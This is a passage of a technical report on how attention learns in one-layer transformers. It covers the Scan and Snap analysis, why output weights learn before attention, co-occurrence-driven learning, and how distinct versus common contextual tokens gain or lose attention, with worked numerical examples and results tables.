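# How attention learns in one-layer transformers: training dynamics, token composition and what carries over to large language models

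## What a one-layer transformer computes and how it is trained

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a language model, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design. Its central part is attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the prediction and gives some of those tokens more weight than others. These weights result from training, which makes many small corrections to the numbers inside the network.

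Large language models stack many layers, and it is hard to analyze mathematically how they all change together during training. Theorists therefore often study a one-layer transformer, which has a single attention layer followed by output weights that turn its result into a prediction. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) derived equations for how every weight in such a model changes during training and solved them under some assumptions. Several later analyses start from a similar set-up. This report does not cover separate research on how a trained transformer can fit a regression to examples in its prompt, such as the recent *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026).

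### From tokens to a prediction

The vocabulary has $M$ tokens. For each token $l$, the model stores an embedding $u_l$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. These embeddings are the rows of a table $U$.

The input is a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The model predicts the next token, $x_{T+1}$, from the position of the last token, $x_T$, which is called the query token. The earlier tokens are called contextual tokens.

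Three matrices do the work of attention. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the query token's embedding into a query vector $q$, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns each contextual token's embedding into a key vector $k_t$. The match between the two is the attention logit:

$$s_t = \frac{q^\top k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad q = W_Q^\top u_{x_T}, \quad k_t = W_K^\top u_{x_t}.$$

The product $q^\top k_t$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Such sums grow with the length of the lists, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large sums would push the next step, the softmax, into a range where it barely responds to changes. They therefore divided the product by $\sqrt{d}$.

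The softmax turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$b_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

The model then uses these weights to average the contextual tokens' embeddings. The result, $\hat u = \sum_t b_t u_{x_t}$, is the token composition. A third matrix, the value matrix $W_V$, is used to compute a score $u_n^\top W_V \hat u$ for every candidate next token $n$, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_n$. Full-size models also have an output matrix and often a separate table of output vectors, but the product of all these matrices still gives one score per pair of tokens.

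### A forward pass by hand

In the four-token input "the river the bank", the query token is "bank". In this example, the only candidates for the next token are "flooded" and "lent", and $d = 4$. The query vector for "bank" is $(2,0,2,0)$, and the key vectors are $(1,0,1,0)$ for "river" and $(0,1,0,1)$ for "the". The dot product with "river" is $2 + 2 = 4$, which gives a logit of $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$. The dot product with "the" is zero. The last two columns below give the score that each contextual token would contribute if it had all the attention.

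| Contextual token | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention weight | Score for "flooded" | Score for "lent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | 0 | 1 |
| river | 2 | 7.389 | 0.787 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | 0 | 1 |

The token composition is 0.787 "river" and 0.213 "the". The score for "flooded" is $0.787 \times 2 = 1.574$, and the score for "lent" is $0.213 \times 1 = 0.213$. The second softmax converts these scores to probabilities, giving "flooded" about 0.80.

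If the attention is instead spread evenly, one third on each position, both candidates score 0.667 and each has probability 0.50. The output scores are unchanged, so the improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 comes entirely from where the attention goes.

### Two tables in place of the matrices

The example needed only two kinds of number: a logit for each pair of query token and contextual token, and a score for each pair of contextual token and next token. Tian and colleagues collect them in two tables with $M$ rows and $M$ columns:

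$$Z = \frac{U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Y = U W_V^\top U^\top.$$

Row "bank", column "river" of $Z$ holds the attention logit 2. Row "river", column "flooded" of $Y$ holds the output score 2. Together, $Z$ and $Y$ determine every prediction, so the separate matrices are not needed to compute it.

They then treat the entries of $Z$ and $Y$ as the trainable parameters, which makes the equations manageable. An entry of $Z$ can change on its own, whereas a change to $W_K$ shifts the logits of many token pairs at once, by amounts that depend on the current $W_Q$. The practice is common. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) merges the query and key matrices in the same way and lists eight earlier studies that do so. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) uses two similar tables but keeps the embeddings inside them trainable.

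With the 50,272 tokens of OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, each table would have about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody trains a real model this way. Gradient descent on the tables also follows a slightly different path from gradient descent on the matrices, because a step on a matrix changes many table entries together. The theorems therefore describe a process close to ordinary training but not identical to it. When Tian and colleagues trained models with the ordinary matrices on Wikipedia text, attention also narrowed and then nearly stopped changing.

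### How training changes the tables

Training needs a measure of error. For next-token prediction it is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\log p_{x_{T+1}}.$$

If "flooded" is correct, the loss is 0.69 under even attention and 0.23 with the weights in the table above. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each adjustable number $\theta$ and moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \partial L / \partial \theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Theorists usually study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. It is a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\partial L/\partial\theta$, which they can sometimes solve exactly.

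The downhill direction for the output scores is $e_{x_{T+1}} - p$, where $e_{x_{T+1}}$ is a list with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. A step in this direction raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's predicted probability. Each contextual token's row of $Y$ moves in this direction, in proportion to the attention the token receives.

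The attention logits take one more step, because they act through the softmax. Stack the attention weights into a list $b$. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s} = \mathrm{diag}(b) - b\,b^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(b)$ is a square table with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Entry by entry, raising logit $t$ increases its own weight at rate $b_t(1-b_t)$ and reduces another weight $b_j$ at rate $b_t b_j$. Since the weights must sum to one, attention that one token gains has to come from the others.

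Let $g_t$ be the helpfulness of contextual token $t$, meaning the rate at which the loss would fall if its attention weight grew. It equals the token's row of $Y$ multiplied entry by entry with $e_{x_{T+1}} - p$ and added up. Combining it with the softmax derivative gives

$$\frac{ds_t}{dt} = \eta_Z\, b_t \Big( g_t - \sum_j b_j g_j \Big),$$

where $\eta_Z$ is the learning rate for attention, and the $t$ under $ds_t$ stands for training time. In words, a token's logit rises when attending to it helps the prediction more than the current average, and falls when it helps less. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this rule, as does Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*. Litman points out that it has the same form as a standard update in reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if it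 pays better than average. The match is a matter of algebra, and any softmax-weighted average would show it.

Suppose attention in the example starts out even, so both candidates have probability 0.5. The helpfulness of "river" is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, that of "the" is $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, and the average over the three positions is zero. With a learning rate of 1, the logit for "river" rises by $\tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac13$. Each "the" contributes $-\tfrac16$ to the same entry of $Z$, so that entry falls by $\tfrac13$. This one step raises the probability of "flooded" from 0.50 to about 0.62.

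The two updates also reinforce each other. When a token gains attention, training corrects its output scores faster. This tends to make the token more helpful, which increases its attention further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this loop as the source of specialisation in attention.

*Scan and Snap* also rescales the token composition to length one before the output step. This changes what the rule subtracts, but the changes within a row of $Z$ still add up to zero, so some logits can rise only if others fall.

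### What one layer can express

The model so far lacks one component that ordinary transformers have. In these, the query token's own embedding also travels directly to the output, past the attention layer. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, write the resulting scores for a one-layer model without positions as

$$\text{scores} = B_{x_T} + \sum_t b_t\, D_{x_t},$$

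where $B_{x_T}$ is a row of scores that depends only on the current token, and $D$ plays the part of $Y$.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained that the direct term can hold bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows the current one. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The attention term holds what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token jointly make a next token more likely. For example, if "keep" appears somewhere earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely. In the weights of trained one-layer models, they found that much of the attention layer's capacity went into copying, where an earlier token makes itself more likely to appear again.

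The skip-trigrams come with a restriction. $Z$ links the current token to the earlier one, $Y$ links the earlier token to the next one, and no table holds all three. If one attention computation favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in trained models. (Formal proofs of what one layer cannot do are a later matter.)

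The skip-trigrams also do not act independently, because the softmax makes every attention weight depend on the rest of the context. With ten copies of "the" before "bank" instead of two, the weight on "river" would drop from 0.79 to 0.42, even though no entry in either table had changed. Describing the model as bigrams plus skip-trigrams is a good guide to what the weights store, but determining its output on a given context still requires running it.

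*Scan and Snap* omits the direct term and prevents the query token from attending to itself, so the query token affects the prediction only through the attention weights. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, restores the direct term.

### The usual simplifications

Most of the theory drops the nonlinear layer (MLP) that follows attention in a standard transformer and also makes some or all of the following simplifications.

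- There are no positions. Ordinary transformers add information about where each token stands. Without it, as Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, put it, the model perceives a sequence as a "bag of words". The analysis then needs only token counts: in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026), which treats a one-layer model of this kind, the attention on a token is its frequency so far times the exponential of its logit, divided by the total over all tokens.
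- Sequences are very long. The frequency of each contextual token then settles at its underlying probability, and chance variation between sequences disappears. Each combination of query token and next token has a single attention pattern at any moment of training, which leaves far fewer quantities to track.
- Embeddings stay fixed and are orthogonal, meaning that the product $u_l^\top u_{l'}$ is zero for any two different tokens. What the model learns about one token then does not leak into another. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, justify this by noting that random vectors in many dimensions are often nearly orthogonal, and the *JoMA* authors checked the assumption in trained models such as Pythia and LLaMA. Exact orthogonality needs at least as many dimensions as tokens, though, and large language models have far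 fewer.
- There is one attention head, where real layers run several attention computations side by side. One head means one table $Z$, and no question of how heads divide the work.
- The optimiser is plain gradient descent, so each weight follows the formulas above directly. In practice, Phuong and Hutter note, most people use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. The difference can matter: when Tian and colleagues switched to Adam in a small experiment, attention settled on different subsets of tokens depending on the learning rate. Wu and colleagues analyse another optimiser, Muon, which reshapes the update of a whole matrix at once.
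- The data are artificial. In *Scan and Snap*, each next token comes with a fixed query token and fixed probabilities for the contextual tokens. In *Focus and Dilution*, each token depends only on the one before it. Because the researchers know the true probabilities, they can calculate what the model ought to learn and compare it with what training produces. Natural text offers no such answer key.

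## Why the output weights learn before the attention weights

In the update rule for the attention logits, the helpfulness $g_t$ of a contextual token has the token's row of output scores in $Y$ as a factor. If $Y$ is zero, every $g_t$ is zero and the logits don't change. The update to $Y$ is nonzero even when the output scores and attention logits are all zero, so $Y$ starts to change at the first step, and the logits can change only after that.

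The same thing happens whenever all the rows of $Y$ are equal. Every token is then exactly as helpful as the average, so no logit rises or falls. Attention can learn only when the output scores differ between tokens.

The rule also gives the size of the lag. Early in training, $e_{x_{T+1}} - p$ is roughly constant, so $Y$ grows in proportion to $\eta_Y t$, where $\eta_Y$ is the learning rate for the output scores and $t$ now stands for training time. The attention logits, whose learning rate is $\eta_Z$, grow at a rate proportional to $Y$, so their size is proportional to $\eta_Y \eta_Z t^2/2$. Attention therefore starts late even when the two learning rates are equal. For example, if both rates and the other constants are 1, then at time 0.1 the output scores are about 0.1 and the logits about 0.005.

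Suppose a model trains on two sequences, "the river the bank", followed by "flooded", and "the loan the bank", followed by "lent". Both tables start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and each step uses both sequences. In the first step, the score of "river" for "flooded" rises by $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = 0.167$, and so does the score of "loan" for "lent". The scores of "the" stay at zero because the updates from the two sequences cancel. The attention logits do not change. In the second step, the helpfulness of "river" is 0.157, compared with an average of 0.052, and its attention logit rises by 0.035. After this step, the score of "river" for "flooded" is 0.32.

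Real models start from small random numbers, not from zero, so attention receives some signal at the first step. But that signal reflects random output scores and has nothing to do with the data. Tian and colleagues treat the starting values as zero because the entries of both tables begin as products of independent random vectors.

### Word associations come first in translation models

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of this order in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, which studied recurrent translation models rather than transformers. These models read a sentence word by word and use attention to look back at the input. The paper proposed that training has two stages. While attention is still roughly even, the model learns which input words go with which output words, simply because they often occur in the same sentence pair. Later, attention moves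 to the input words that the model can already translate.

The early stage can be derived for a simplified model that averages all the input words. The derivation uses a table $C$ of co-occurrence counts, in which each sentence pair containing input word $i$ and output word $o$ adds $1/L$ to $C_{i,o}$, where $L$ is the length of the input. At the start of training, the probability that $i$ translates to $o$ grows in proportion to the amount by which $C_{i,o}$ exceeds the average of row $i$. The same table appears in IBM Model 1, a 1993 algorithm for matching words across translations.

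To test the idea in full models, they trained one copy normally and another with its attention frozen at equal weights. For each input position, they computed how likely the frozen copy would be to produce the correct output if it attended only to that position. They then checked how often the position with the most attention in the normal copy ranked in the top 5% by this measure. For text classification, they also ran the reverse test, training only the attention layer with everything else frozen at random values, and compared the resulting attention with that of the normal copy.

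| Dataset | Chance | Attention frozen, rest trained | Rest frozen, attention trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5% | 53% | 9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| Multi30k (English to German) | 7% | 31% | not run |
| IWSLT'14 (German to English) | 7% | 36% | not run |

A model that never learned to attend thus predicts fairly well where a normal model will attend, while the reverse test gives a much weaker result. Agreement rose and then fell during training, and these are the peak values. The gap is also small on the Sentiment Treebank.

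In the copying test, the model had to copy its input, and each input was a permutation of the same 40 words. Every output therefore contained all 40 words, so co-occurrence gave no information about which input word matched which output word. Across 20 random starts, the model sometimes failed to learn the task. When each input instead used 40 words drawn from a set of 60, it succeeded every time. One of the researchers wrote that they had expected copying always to work, but that the theory had predicted otherwise.

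Training did not always fail, though, so some random starting points must give attention a usable direction. Snell and colleagues tested this by combining eight attention heads. Training was likely to fail if none of the eight starting points would have worked alone, but it usually succeeded if even one would have. One head can express the task, so the extra heads helped only by making it easier to learn.

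A model can learn the word associations without then learning attention. When the model had to apply a fixed shuffle to the input instead of copying it, it always failed, even with the 60-word vocabulary. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent network's built-in bias toward reading in order. Recurrent networks also leak information about one word into later positions. This cannot happen in a one-layer transformer, because attention reads each token's embedding directly.

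### Two phases from random starting weights

The zero-gradient argument above uses the merged tables $Y$ and $Z$. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the ordinary query, key and value matrices together with a linear layer, all from random values, and showed that the lag still appears.

The task is to decide whether two words, say "Bob" and "banana", both appear in a text. Half the examples contain both words, and the rest are split equally between "Bob" alone, "banana" alone and neither. Every text also contains one common word, such as "the", and the remaining words are random filler. Each token acts as the query, and the model adds up the results. When attention is spread evenly across the tokens, the output is therefore close to a plain sum of one score per word.

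In the first phase, the linear layer learns scores that give this sum the right sign. The target words "Bob" and "banana" get positive scores, and the common word "the" gets a negative one that acts as a threshold. With scores of 2, 2 and −3, for example, a text with both target words comes to 1 and a text with only one comes to −1. The target words' scores rise first, which makes the model misclassify texts with only one of them. These mistakes then push the common word's score down. In the experiment, the loss on such texts rose before it fell. By the end of the phase, the attention matrices have barely changed. The model classifies every training example correctly, but only by a small margin, so the loss is still large.

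In the second phase, the loss drops to nearly zero as the attention scores between "Bob" and "banana" rise and the scores between either word and "the" fall.

To prove that last step, Yang and colleagues had to show that no type of example lags behind, and they did so using a property they call "automatic balancing of gradients". Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. If the "Bob"-only texts have more error left than the "banana"-only texts, they slow the growth of Bob's score more than the "banana"-only texts slow the growth of banana's. Since the common word's score keeps falling, the output on "Bob"-only texts then drops faster, and their error shrinks until the two groups are level again. The common word's score also falls faster than either target's score rises, but more slowly than the two rise together. This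 keeps the sum of the common word's score and one target's score negative throughout, and the sum of all three scores positive.

The set-up somewhat favours a lag in the attention weights. The proof starts the attention matrices at smaller random values than the linear layer, which makes the attention scores change more slowly. It also assumes that each filler word occurs only once in the training set. Nearly even attention is enough to classify every example, so although the output weights learn first, the result doesn't show that they have to.

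### Why the order can be necessary

Ordinary feedforward networks can often learn a task with one gradient step on the first layer, followed by training the output layer. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved that the equivalent procedure fails for a one-layer transformer on a very simple problem.

The alphabet has $d$ symbols, and the model must report whether one of them, the target, occurs in a string. Strings can be of any length, and their lengths follow a distribution under which exactly half contain the target. A fixed extra token acts as the query, so there is only one attention logit $\alpha_i$ and one output weight $\beta_i$ per symbol. The output is

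$$f = \sum_i \beta_i c_i - 1,$$

where $c_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$. It should be $+1$ if the target occurs and $-1$ if not, and the loss is half the squared error. The ideal solution gives the target an output weight of 2, gives every other symbol 0, and puts nearly all attention on the target whenever it is there.

**Training attention alone fails.** Suppose the output weights are fixed in advance and the target is the symbol with the smallest output weight. If that weight is at least 1, the output is never negative, so the model is wrong on every string without the target. If it is below 1, consider a string without the target and a new string made by inserting copies of the target into it. The sum in $f$ is a weighted average, so adding a symbol with a weight below 1 cannot raise it from below 1 to above 1. The model is therefore wrong on at least one of the two strings,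 and no choice of attention weights avoids this.

**Training only the output weights also fails.** Suppose the attention is fixed and the target is the symbol with the lowest attention logit. In a string of more than $d$ symbols, a single copy of the target receives at most $1/(d+1)$ of the attention, so detecting it requires an output weight of order $d$. With that weight, a string made up only of the target gives an output of order $d$ instead of 1. Only about one string in $d^2$ consists entirely of the target, but the squared error on such a string is of order $d^2$, so the average loss stays above a positive constant.

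This result depends on using squared error. If only the sign of the output mattered, attention spread evenly over the string, with a very large output weight on the target, would classify almost every string correctly, much as in the first phase of Yang and colleagues' model. Training the output weights alone is also enough if there are $d$ heads, each fixed on a different symbol. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that it is not enough with up to order $\sqrt d$ heads, provided the output weights stay moderate in size.

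**Taking one attention step before training the output weights fails.** If the initial output weights are all equal, the attention step does nothing. Unequal weights do not help in general, because they are chosen without knowing the target. If attention starts out even, the step's changes to the target's own logit sum to zero over all $d$ possible targets, so there is at least one target whose logit does not rise. In many long strings that target still gets less than $4/d$ of the attention, and output training runs into the same problem as before. The proven lower bound on the loss is only 1/6912, but in the paper's experiments the loss after this schedule averaged 0.36 on the same scale.

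**Training works if it updates the output weights, then the attention weights, then the output weights again.** All weights start at zero, so the model initially outputs $-1$ for every string and is wrong only on strings that contain the target.

1. One step on the output weights raises each symbol's weight in proportion to how much of these strings it fills. That is $2/d$ on average for the target and about half as much for any other symbol. With $d = 50$ and a step size of 10, the target's weight becomes 0.40 and the others 0.20. This is co-occurrence counting again.
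2. One step on the attention logits now has a direction. It raises the target's logit and lowers all the others equally. The gap in the output weights is small, so the step size has to be large, of order $d^2$ for a fixed step size in phase 1. After it, nearly all attention goes to the target whenever it occurs.
3. With attention fixed, the loss is a simple bowl-shaped function of the output weights. Ordinary gradient descent brings the target's weight close to 2 and the others close to 0, in a number of steps of order $d \ln d$ for a fixed target loss.

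The analysis of these phases uses exact averages over all strings. With a finite sample, reaching a fixed accuracy takes $O(d \ln d)$ examples, or at most a constant times $d \ln d$. The model has to estimate the frequency of each of the $d$ symbols well enough to distinguish the target from the others. Doubling the alphabet from 50 to 100 symbols raises $d \ln d$ from about 196 to 461, a factor of about 2.4. It is unknown whether fewer examples would be enough.

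### How far the order carries over

Han and Ghoshdastidar tried the same schedules on five more tasks, with 50 random starts each. "OR" tests whether the input contains at least one of two target symbols, and "AND" tests whether it contains both. "Even pairs" amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. In "in-context bigram", the model finds an earlier copy of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it, with a fixed first layer performing part of the computation. In "single-location regression", the target is a number determined by one position in the input. The table gives test accuracy, except in the last row, which gives test loss.

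| Task | Both trained together | Attention only | Output only | Attention, output | Output, attention, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| OR | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AND | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Even pairs | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| In-context bigram | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Single-location regression (loss) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

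The three-phase schedule matches ordinary joint training on every task except AND. In joint training, the output weights also separated before attention moved, though on even pairs the gap was very short.

The AND task needs more than one head, and the experiments used four. With random starting weights, some heads may favour a target symbol in their output weights, giving attention a useful signal before the output weights are trained. That would explain why training attention alone works so well. The three-phase schedule fell short because often only one head settled firmly on a target, while joint training reliably got two heads to settle on the two targets. Han and Ghoshdastidar expect the training order to matter most for small models with few heads.

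The delay in learning attention may also explain why a transformer's loss sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that slow learning of the attention pattern prolongs such plateaus, but left open why it is slow. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a single-layer transformer learned a task in which each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of a few of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in sudden jumps, but when the researchers set the attention pattern themselves, it learned the task at once. The zero-gradient argument suggests why the attention pattern is slow to learn. If the input bits are random, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the sum, so uniform attention gives the output weights nothing to learn about individual tokens, as with Snell and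 colleagues' permutations.

### Analyses that assume fast output weights

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian and colleagues assume that the output weights learn much faster than attention, which lets them solve for $Y$ while treating attention as constant. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this common assumption "may reflect a necessary order of learning". Their results support it for the start of training, but the gradient argument does not justify assuming it throughout training. Once $Y$ is large, it speeds up attention, which can then overtake the output weights.

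On the even pairs task, attention finishes learning before the output weights. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, proved that both grow rapidly at first, and that attention then stays almost unchanged while the output weights keep growing logarithmically. Their learning rate schedule contributes to this, since it gives attention a higher rate in the early phase and lowers it afterwards. But Han and Ghoshdastidar also saw attention finish first on this task when both parts had the same learning rate throughout.

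The ratio of learning rates also matters in *Scan and Snap*. Its theory predicts that raising the output learning rate leaves attention more spread out, but in Tian and colleagues' experiments this held only when the output learning rate was more than about twice the attention learning rate.

Training with Adam could reduce the lag further, because a small gradient no longer means a small step. The attention weights would still need informative output scores to move in a useful direction, but they could move quickly even when those scores were small. The proofs of Yang and colleagues and of Han and Ghoshdastidar cover only plain gradient descent or gradient flow.

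Fine-tuning continues training from an already trained model. If that model was trained on large amounts of text, its output weights already distinguish between tokens, so its attention can get a useful signal from the first step. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that their results point to limits on methods that fine-tune only the attention or only the output weights. Applying the results to such models seems to be a stretch, because the proofs require the frozen part to be independent of the target.

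## How attention comes to favour distinctive, frequently co-occurring tokens

Once the output scores differ between tokens, the attention logits start to change. Tian and colleagues proved that, in their model, attention then shifts toward contextual tokens that occur with only one next token and away from tokens that occur with several. Among the tokens that gain attention, those that occur most often with the query token gain the most. The proof relies on artificial data with a simple structure and on several assumptions, some of them quite restrictive.

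### Sequence classes

The data consist of sequence classes, one for each possible next token. A sequence of class $n$ ends with a query token, which $n$ determines, followed by the next token $n$. The contextual tokens are drawn independently, with token $l$ having probability $P(l|n)$. Several next tokens can share a query token. If none did, the task would be trivial because the query token alone would give the answer, as it would if "bank" only ever came before "flooded".

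In the example for this section, "bank" is the query token of two classes.

| Contextual token | Probability if "flooded" comes next | Probability if "lent" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0.4 | 0 |
| rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| mud | 0.2 | 0 |
| loan | 0 | 0.4 |
| cash | 0 | 0.3 |
| debt | 0 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A token is distinct if it has a positive probability with exactly one next token, and common if it has a positive probability with more than one. Here "the" is the only common token.

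In this data model, each next token follows the same query token every time, whereas in natural text "flooded" can follow "bank", "street" or "was". The analysis also assumes that all next tokens are equally frequent in training.

### The assumptions

The theorems rely on three simplifications introduced earlier: no positions, output weights that learn much faster than attention, and infinitely long sequences, in which each token's share equals its probability. The third is a strong assumption, because for a 127-token context the bound in the paper's appendix guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that a token's share lies within 0.12 of its probability. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 18,400 tokens.

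With infinitely long sequences, the total attention on all copies of token $l$ in class $n$ is

$$c_{nl} = \frac{P(l|n)\, e^{z_l}}{\sum_{l'} P(l'|n)\, e^{z_{l'}}},$$

where $z_l$ is the attention logit between the query token and $l$. All logits start at zero, so attention starts out equal to the probabilities in the table.

The model then rescales this list of attention shares to length one, which gives the mixture $f_n$ that the output weights receive. For "flooded", the entries are initially 0.73 for "river", 0.55 for "rain", 0.37 for "mud" and 0.18 for "the". The overlap between two classes is the dot product $f_n^\top f_{n'}$, which is 1 for identical mixtures and 0 for mixtures with no token in common. In the example, the overlap is $0.01/0.30 = 1/30$ and comes entirely from "the".

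A further condition, called weak correlation, requires the classes to overlap, but only a little. The overlaps between all $K$ classes form a matrix $E$ with zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of $E$ must all have absolute values of at least $6/\sqrt{M}$ and less than $1/K$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size.

Both limits can hold only if $K < \sqrt{M}/6$. With the 50,272 tokens of OPT-175B, that allows at most 37 different next tokens, and only six if all the classes overlap equally. The two-class example needs a vocabulary of at least 32,400 tokens. The lower limit is probably stricter than necessary, because the proof uses it to outweigh error terms of order $1/M$, and a smaller value would also do that. Still, the theorems as stated cover far fewer next tokens than any language model has to predict.

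### What the output weights send back

The update rule for attention depends on the helpfulness of each contextual token. Theorem 1 of *Scan and Snap* gives these values as a list $g_n$ for a sequence of class $n$:

$$g_n = \gamma \Big( \iota_n f_n - \sum_{n' \neq n} \beta_{nn'} f_{n'} \Big).$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets the overall speed. It grows at first, as the output scores grow, and shrinks later, when the predictions are nearly correct. The coefficient $\iota_n$ is close to 1, and $\beta_{nn'}$ is close to the overlap between the two classes when overlaps are small.

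The formula follows from what the output weights have learned by then. They have to recognise the mixture $f_n$ without reacting to the mixtures of other classes. Apart from small error terms, the list in the large brackets has product 1 with $f_n$ and product 0 with every other mixture. If no classes overlapped, $f_n$ itself would do the job. Because "the" appears in both classes of the example, the output weights have to subtract a little of the "lent" mixture from the "flooded" mixture. With two classes and overlap $\rho$, the result is

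$$g_1 = \gamma\, \frac{f_1 - \rho f_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The subtraction reduces the helpfulness of "the" from 0.183 to 0.177, in units of $\gamma$. That of "river" stays at about 0.73.

The theorem also requires the output scores to start at zero and training to run for far more than $K^2$ steps. Its proof slightly alters the update of $Y$ so that a step on one class leaves the scores for the other classes' mixtures unchanged. According to a remark in the appendix, ordinary gradient descent gives the same result at a lower effective learning rate if all overlaps are equal. But the calculation there sums over next tokens as if they included the whole vocabulary, which the weak-correlation condition rules out, so the remark does not prove this claim.

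### Why distinct tokens rise and a common token falls

Because of the rescaling, the update rule for attention differs a little from the one for the plain model. In class $n$, the logit of token $l$ changes at the rate

$$\eta_Z\, f_{nl}\,\big(g_{nl} - f_{nl}\, f_n^\top g_n\big).$$

Inserting $g_n$ makes the term with $\iota_n$ cancel, because adding more of $f_n$ to a mixture that already points along $f_n$ changes nothing after rescaling. Only the terms from other classes remain:

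$$\frac{dz_l}{dt} = \eta_Z\, \gamma \sum_n f_{nl} \sum_{n' \neq n} \beta_{nn'} \Big[ (f_n^\top f_{n'})\, f_{nl} - f_{n'l} \Big],$$

where the outer sum runs over the next tokens that share the query token. In this model, then, attention learns only because classes overlap. If no two classes shared a token, every logit would stay at zero, however well the output weights had learned.

For a distinct token of class $n$, $f_{n'l}$ is zero in every other class, which leaves

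$$\frac{dz_l}{dt} = \eta_Z\, f_{nl}^2\, \xi_n, \qquad \xi_n = \gamma \sum_{n' \neq n} \beta_{nn'}\, f_n^\top f_{n'}.$$

The factor $\xi_n$ measures how strongly the overlap with other classes pushes attention in class $n$. Tian and colleagues prove that it is always positive, so the logit of every distinct token rises (the first half of Theorem 2). The rate of increase is proportional to $f_{nl}^2$, so the logit of a token with twice the attention rises four times as fast.

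The second half concerns data with a single common token. All overlap between classes then comes from this token, and the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dz_l}{dt} = -\eta_Z \sum_n (1 - f_{nl}^2)\, \xi_n.$$

The common token's logit falls as long as at least one of the next tokens has a distinct token. If none does, the common token already has all the attention, so nothing can change.

In the example, the initial rates in units of $\eta_Z \xi_n$ are +0.53 for "river", +0.30 for "rain", +0.13 for "mud" and −1.93 for "the". The three tokens of the "lent" class rise at the same rates as their counterparts. Before rounding, the seven rates sum to zero.

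The claim that every distinct token's logit rises depends on the rescaling. In the plain model from the start of this report, one step on the output weights gives "river", "rain", "mud" and "the" helpfulness values in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The average, weighted by attention, is 0.29 on the same scale. Because "mud" is below this average, its logit falls from the start, even though "mud" is a perfect sign that "flooded" comes next. Tian and colleagues justify the rescaling by pointing to similar operations in large models such as LLaMA.

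### Tokens shared by several next tokens

With more than one common token, the theorem no longer guarantees that they all fall. Tian and colleagues prove that they do in a symmetric case where all next tokens share one query token and all logits start at zero. The proof also requires that each common token have the same probability in every class, and that the distinct tokens of any two classes match one to one in their probabilities.

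These conditions are not just a convenience for the proof. For two classes, the equation above makes the change in a token's logit proportional to

$$\rho\,(f_{1l}^2 + f_{2l}^2) - 2 f_{1l} f_{2l}.$$

If $f_{1l}$ is $k$ times $f_{2l}$, the logit rises whenever $k + 1/k > 2/\rho$. The logit of an evenly shared token ($k=1$) always falls, but that of an unevenly shared token can rise if the overlap between the classes is large enough.

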